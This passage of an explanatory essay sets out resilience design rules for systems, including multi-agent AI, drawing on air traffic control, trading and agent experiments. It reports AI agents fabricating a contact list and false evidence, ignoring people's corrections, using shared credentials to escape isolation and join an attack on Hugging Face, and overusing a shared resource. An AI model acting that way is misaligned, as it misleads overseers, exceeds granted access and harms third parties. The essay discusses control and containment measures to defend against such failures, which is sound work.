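Spare time and space do not help against every fault, so useful design rules also have to cover detection, stopping and limits. The cases suggest six rules. New experiments with AI agents support several of them, and a 2023 failure in British air traffic control, which involved no AI, shows where some of them stop working.

### Name the deviation and size the buffer for it

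A buffer protects against only some deviations, so a designer should first write down which ones the system must survive. The description should cover which members may fail, how badly, how many at once, and how long the others will take to react. A k-robust warehouse plan expresses most of this as one number, k, which is how many steps each robot may fall behind.

The number of simultaneous failures a buffer must cover strongly affects how much performance it sacrifices, as in Bertsimas and Sim's weight-limit problem. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) applies their method to setting product prices, where the planner chooses how many products may miss their demand forecasts by the maximum assumed amount.

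*Efficient Robust Dispatch of Combined Heat and Power Systems* (2020) gives figures for this choice in a system that supplies heat and electricity. A plan that allowed for every uncertain quantity being at its worst had an expected cost of $65,265. Allowing for fewer deviations cut that cost by 1.4%, but the plan then broke its limits at a rate of 3.5%. The researchers drew their million test cases from the ranges they had planned for, so the figures don't show what happens when errors fall outside those ranges.

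An unanticipated error disrupted British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. An airline's flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris included two different waypoints with the same name. NATS, which runs the service, found that this plan put both its flight-planning system and the backup into a fail-safe mode. The problem had not occurred in 15 million earlier plans, according to *Report reveals cause of UK's air traffic control outage* (Bovenizer, 2023). Designers cannot size a buffer for a deviation they have not thought of, so the other rules have to limit damage whatever its cause.

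### Detect deviations independently

R2IM's manager uses cameras to check cars' positions, because a car that sends a false position will not flag it as false. A team of AI agents can similarly fetch evidence again from its source instead of asking another agent for a second copy.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs, *When Messages Go Wrong*. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning. When messages arrived incomplete, 76% of such failures gave no immediate warning, because the next agent could still read the messages and carry on.

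A smaller test corrupted the evidence that one agent passed to the next. Without protection, a chain of agents failed in all 18 runs. With a check and a fresh copy of the evidence, it succeeded in all 18. When the same corruption also reached the fresh copy, the chain again failed in all 18. A flat team, which had a second route for the evidence, needed no extra protection until the fault reached both routes.

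Having a second route seems to matter more than what the team structure is called. Hierarchies did best in Huang and colleagues' tests, but here they did as badly as chains because both had only one route.

Agents can keep the overhead of checking fairly low by fetching fresh evidence only after a check fails. Agents that did this made two fewer requests per fault-free run than when they always fetched it, a reduction of 13% to 15%.

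Giving a checker better information may help more than improving the checker itself. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model that directed work through a seven-stage pipeline reduced the spread of errors about 5.5-fold. But the researchers had given the model a trusted value from earlier in the pipeline, and they attribute most of the improvement to that value.

A shared record is not an independent check if the agents write it themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly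 told them there was no list. The agents came from several companies, so using a mix of models did not prevent the mistake.

### Stop new commitments first

At the simulated intersection, refusing new reservations prevented most of the crashes, and the emergency signal to cars already on their way prevented a few more. Blocking new actions first matters because most of the harm usually comes from actions that haven't started yet.

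In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in teams of AI agents. They planted a fault and raised the alarm after other agents had read the faulty output. Across seven workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable at that point, but the agents had issued only one of them, so cancelling the actions already in the queue would have missed the other 75.

Airlock, a control program, can first block every route from the affected agents to the actions it protects. Once each site confirms the block, Airlock releases whatever it does not need to hold. In the main tests, half of the confirmations came within 0.18 seconds, so healthy work did not wait long.

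Stopping cannot undo what has already happened. In a simulated home service with a late alarm, seven wrong lamp commands had typically gone through before anyone could respond. The assistant had also absorbed the wrong schedule and gave no correct answers afterwards, even where Airlock blocked every later lamp command. Stopping also depends on someone raising the alarm. In most of these tests, the researchers raised it themselves and correctly identified the faulty output.

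### Give every member a safe fallback

When the British flight-planning system stopped, staff processed flight plans by hand. NATS reports that they maintained safety throughout. But capacity fell from 800 plans an hour to about 60, according to The Stack, a technology news site, and more than 700,000 passengers had flights delayed or cancelled. A fallback with more capacity would need many more trained people, who would have little to do on a normal day.

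The automatic backup failed on the same flight plan within 20 seconds. A fallback for bad input has to work differently from the system it replaces, and people have to be able to reach it. The Independent (2024) reports that the senior engineer was on call rather than on site, and that trouble verifying a password delayed the repair.

In a team of AI agents, the coordinator is often an agent that starts others and gives them tasks. If somebody shuts it down, those helpers may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues propose that the coordinator pass any shutdown on to its helpers, and that each helper also have a time limit. The time limit is the better fallback because it works even if the coordinator fails before it can send a message, but it will also stop some helpers that are working correctly but slowly.

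A fallback can still cause trouble when many members use it together, as the stopped robotaxis did.

### Keep a failure in one part

Dividing a system limits how far a fault can spread, but the divisions have to match the paths faults take. Zhan and colleagues compared several ways to contain a faulty agent. Airlock traces the affected agents by recording which agents have read which outputs.

| What the operator stops | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Healthy work kept (median) |
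|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Every agent the fault has reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Selected routes from those agents to protected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. The researchers repeated the experiment with real lamps in four rooms and six combinations of language models. Airlock blocked every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alarm. Stopping every affected agent silenced the building's assistant, but the selective method let it answer five of six questions correctly.

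Isolating agents from one another does little good if they share a component that anyone can write to. Zhan and colleagues cite the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents meant to be isolated used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

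### Cap speed and size

A limit on each member restricts the damage it can do before anyone reacts:

maximum harm = actions allowed per second × harm per action × seconds until someone stops it.

A limit on each task would have worked better at Knight than a limit on the firm's total trading speed. Its router made almost 1,500 trades a second on average, but the firm handled about a tenth of American share trading, so a total limit low enough to help would have blocked its normal business. A limit of 100 trades for each of the 212 small customer orders would have stopped the router at 21,200 trades instead of 4 million.

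Safeguards may need caps too. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a long outage in northern Virginia. It partly involved load balancers, which spread requests across servers and use health checks to decide which servers to avoid. AWS says failures in those checks caused connection errors for some load balancers during a period of more than eight hours. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's plan to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The plan is sensible, but it is weak evidence because AWS made it after the outage. With such a cap, a load balancer may also keep sending some requests to servers that really have failed.

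An individual cap also doesn't prevent problems that arise when many members each stay within it. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that share a daily allowance for a paid software service. Each agent's use is reasonable, but together they exhaust the allowance and all of them stall. Preventing this requires a limit on the group as a whole.

### How buffers erode

Unused margin looks like waste because its benefit is that accidents don't happen. When the US Navy shortened a carrier's preparation, the crew managed anyway, which would make the next cut easier to defend. It is similarly tempting to cut an expert who sits idle on most shifts, although it is unclear whether NATS kept its senior engineer on call rather than on site to save money.

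Competition adds to the pressure. Reid and colleagues argue that if one organisation tells its agents to spare a shared resource, rivals whose agents take more will quickly outcompete it. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. This shows that agents may overuse a shared resource, but it is weaker evidence that organisations whose agents take less will lose to rivals.

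Reid and colleagues also expect fully automated arrangements to displace those with human review because full automation is faster. This forecast is plausible but uncertain.

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that members take more risk because a buffer exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, though later research has generally found a smaller effect than he did. Traders who sell early because they expect a halt are also adapting to a safeguard. The closest result for AI agents comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who found that teams checked less than single agents. However, they did not test whether agents become careless when they know about a buffer.

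Binding rules have kept some margins in place. The single-fault rule applies to every grid operator, so none can gain an advantage by ignoring it, and customers pay for the margin through their bills. Spain's rule on reactive power had no penalty, and several plants missed the target. Penalties alone are not enough, because a fine imposed after a failure comes too late to prevent it. Knight was already subject to a rule on order limits, but its limit did not work, and an inspector might have discovered this by sending a faulty test order.

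Reid and colleagues point to research on fisheries and other commons, which people have sustained with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. For AI agents, they propose that the shared platform enforce quotas or charge for use. A charge gives each user a reason to save, but a rich user can still pay to use up the buffer. A quota prevents that, though it may leave capacity unused while another user needs it.

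### When safeguards conflict

Isolation makes it harder to share reserves. In the earlier example, ten power regions needed ten times as much reserve when they were separated. A link that lets regions share reserves in ordinary trouble but disconnects in a crisis can provide much of the benefit of both sharing and isolation, as the lines between Spain and France did in 2025. But the link has to disconnect in response to the right signal, and the region that loses it must then rely on its own reserves.

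More checking adds delay. In tests with almost no real work, Airlock added 165 to 836 milliseconds to each handoff between agents, compared with 7 to 50 for a simpler system. The delay hardly mattered when the agents had real tasks, and total running time was within 8.5% of the simpler system's, faster or slower. But when Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Airlock correctly did not declare any incident contained, but harmful actions still occurred after the alarm in 21 of 22 runs.

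Human reviewers can fall behind in the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Both would make the loss of speed visible, so managers would have to accept it openly or hire more reviewers.

Automatic stops can do harm by stopping too much. In Britain, one flight plan halted automatic processing of all the others. NATS explains that the system could not reject the plan without a clear understanding of it, which is a fair concern when the plan describes a real aircraft. Setting that plan aside for a person to review and processing the rest would still have stopped much less. That requires a system that can identify which item caused the fault, just as Airlock's selective method requires a record of who read what.

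Design rules also conflict on whether to announce when a stop will happen. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds for pausing access to a shared resource secret, so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy would also reduce the rush to act before a trading halt. But it prevents honest agents from planning for a pause, and they may mistake it for a breakdown.

### What researchers propose for AI agents

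In an August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems by who can enforce the rules. An organisation that runs every agent can set permissions, record actions and shut everything down. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents, so the platform has to watch for patterns across all of them. Reid and colleagues suggest that platforms require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and pause activity when too many agents act in unison.

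On the open internet, no operator can halt a spreading failure alone, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to stop activity across a whole network. The report presents its controls as options because a control that suits a bank may be excessive for a travel-booking assistant. Much of the report concerns the future, since the companies consulted for it rarely connected agents on purpose.

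*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research available up to June 2026. It defines five boundaries for an agent: with its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and outside content such as web pages. At each boundary, a contract sets what trust, authority, abilities and stored information may pass. If an agent reads a web page and treats a sentence in it as an order, the page has gained authority the contract did not give it.

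According to Jing and colleagues, researchers have fairly mature tests for attacks through users and outside content. Research is much less systematic on how to isolate agents from one another and how to recover after a fault reaches shared memory. These gaps matter most for tightly coordinated teams.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fetch evidence again from its source | Worked in experiments while one route to the source was sound |
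| Hold only what a fault has reached | Worked in Airlock's main tests, given a correct alarm, but not with an overloaded central record |
| Limit each agent's permissions and running time | Airlock detected violations in 35 of 36 faulty runs |
| Pause activity across a platform | Experience from stock markets, with mixed results |
| Halt activity across several platforms | No such mechanism exists |

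### Measuring the trade-off

An operator can measure what a buffer costs and what it protects by running the same system with and without one fault.

1. Choose one deviation, a measure of nominal performance and a measure of loss.
2. Run the system without the fault and record its performance.
3. Repeat the run with the same tasks and settings, inject the fault, and record the loss.
4. Confirm that the fault reached its target, and exclude the run if it did not.
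5. Repeat with the fault at other times and places, and with different durations.
6. Do all of this for several buffer sizes, including none, and plot loss against nominal performance.

The crossing from the introductory example gives a simple result. One car stalls for ten seconds, and the others always brake in time.

| Buffer | Cars per hour without a fault | Total waiting after the stall |
|---|---|---|
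| 0.2 s | 3,000 | 245 s |
| 0.5 s | 2,400 | 95 s |
| 1.0 s | 1,800 | 45 s |
| 2.0 s | 1,200 | 20 s |

Each step down the table gives up 600 cars an hour. The first step saves 150 seconds of waiting, the next saves 50 and the last only 25. Unless stalls are very common, the last step is hard to justify. If late cars crashed instead of waiting, the harm would change abruptly at some buffer size, and the operator would need to test more sizes around it. Testing ever larger buffers may be pointless, though. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems, extra protection beyond a threshold no longer changes the best plan.

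Software for injecting faults into AI agents already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay a chosen handoff, such as from a planning agent to a coding agent, and log the delay. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that makes an agent's tool fail once, intermittently or permanently. Its developers based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and fixes in open-source projects, which makes the mix more realistic than an invented one.

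Language models can respond differently to the same input, so comparing one run with a fault to one without it gives only weak evidence of the fault's effect. Zhou and colleagues compared repeated, matched runs of each kind. Jing and colleagues recommend recording where a failure began, which boundaries it crossed and what harm it did, alongside task performance and overhead. They also recommend testing whether the system recovers.

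The operator should then test the design under conditions that were not used to create it. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* does this for electricity buying. It plots the cost of plans at several levels of protection, then tests the plans against other possible prices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend starting in simulation and increasing real exposure in stages, because agents that are safe alone may not be safe together.

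Another set of runs should put the same fault into several members at once, because testing a fault in only one member cannot show how the buffer handles a shared fault.
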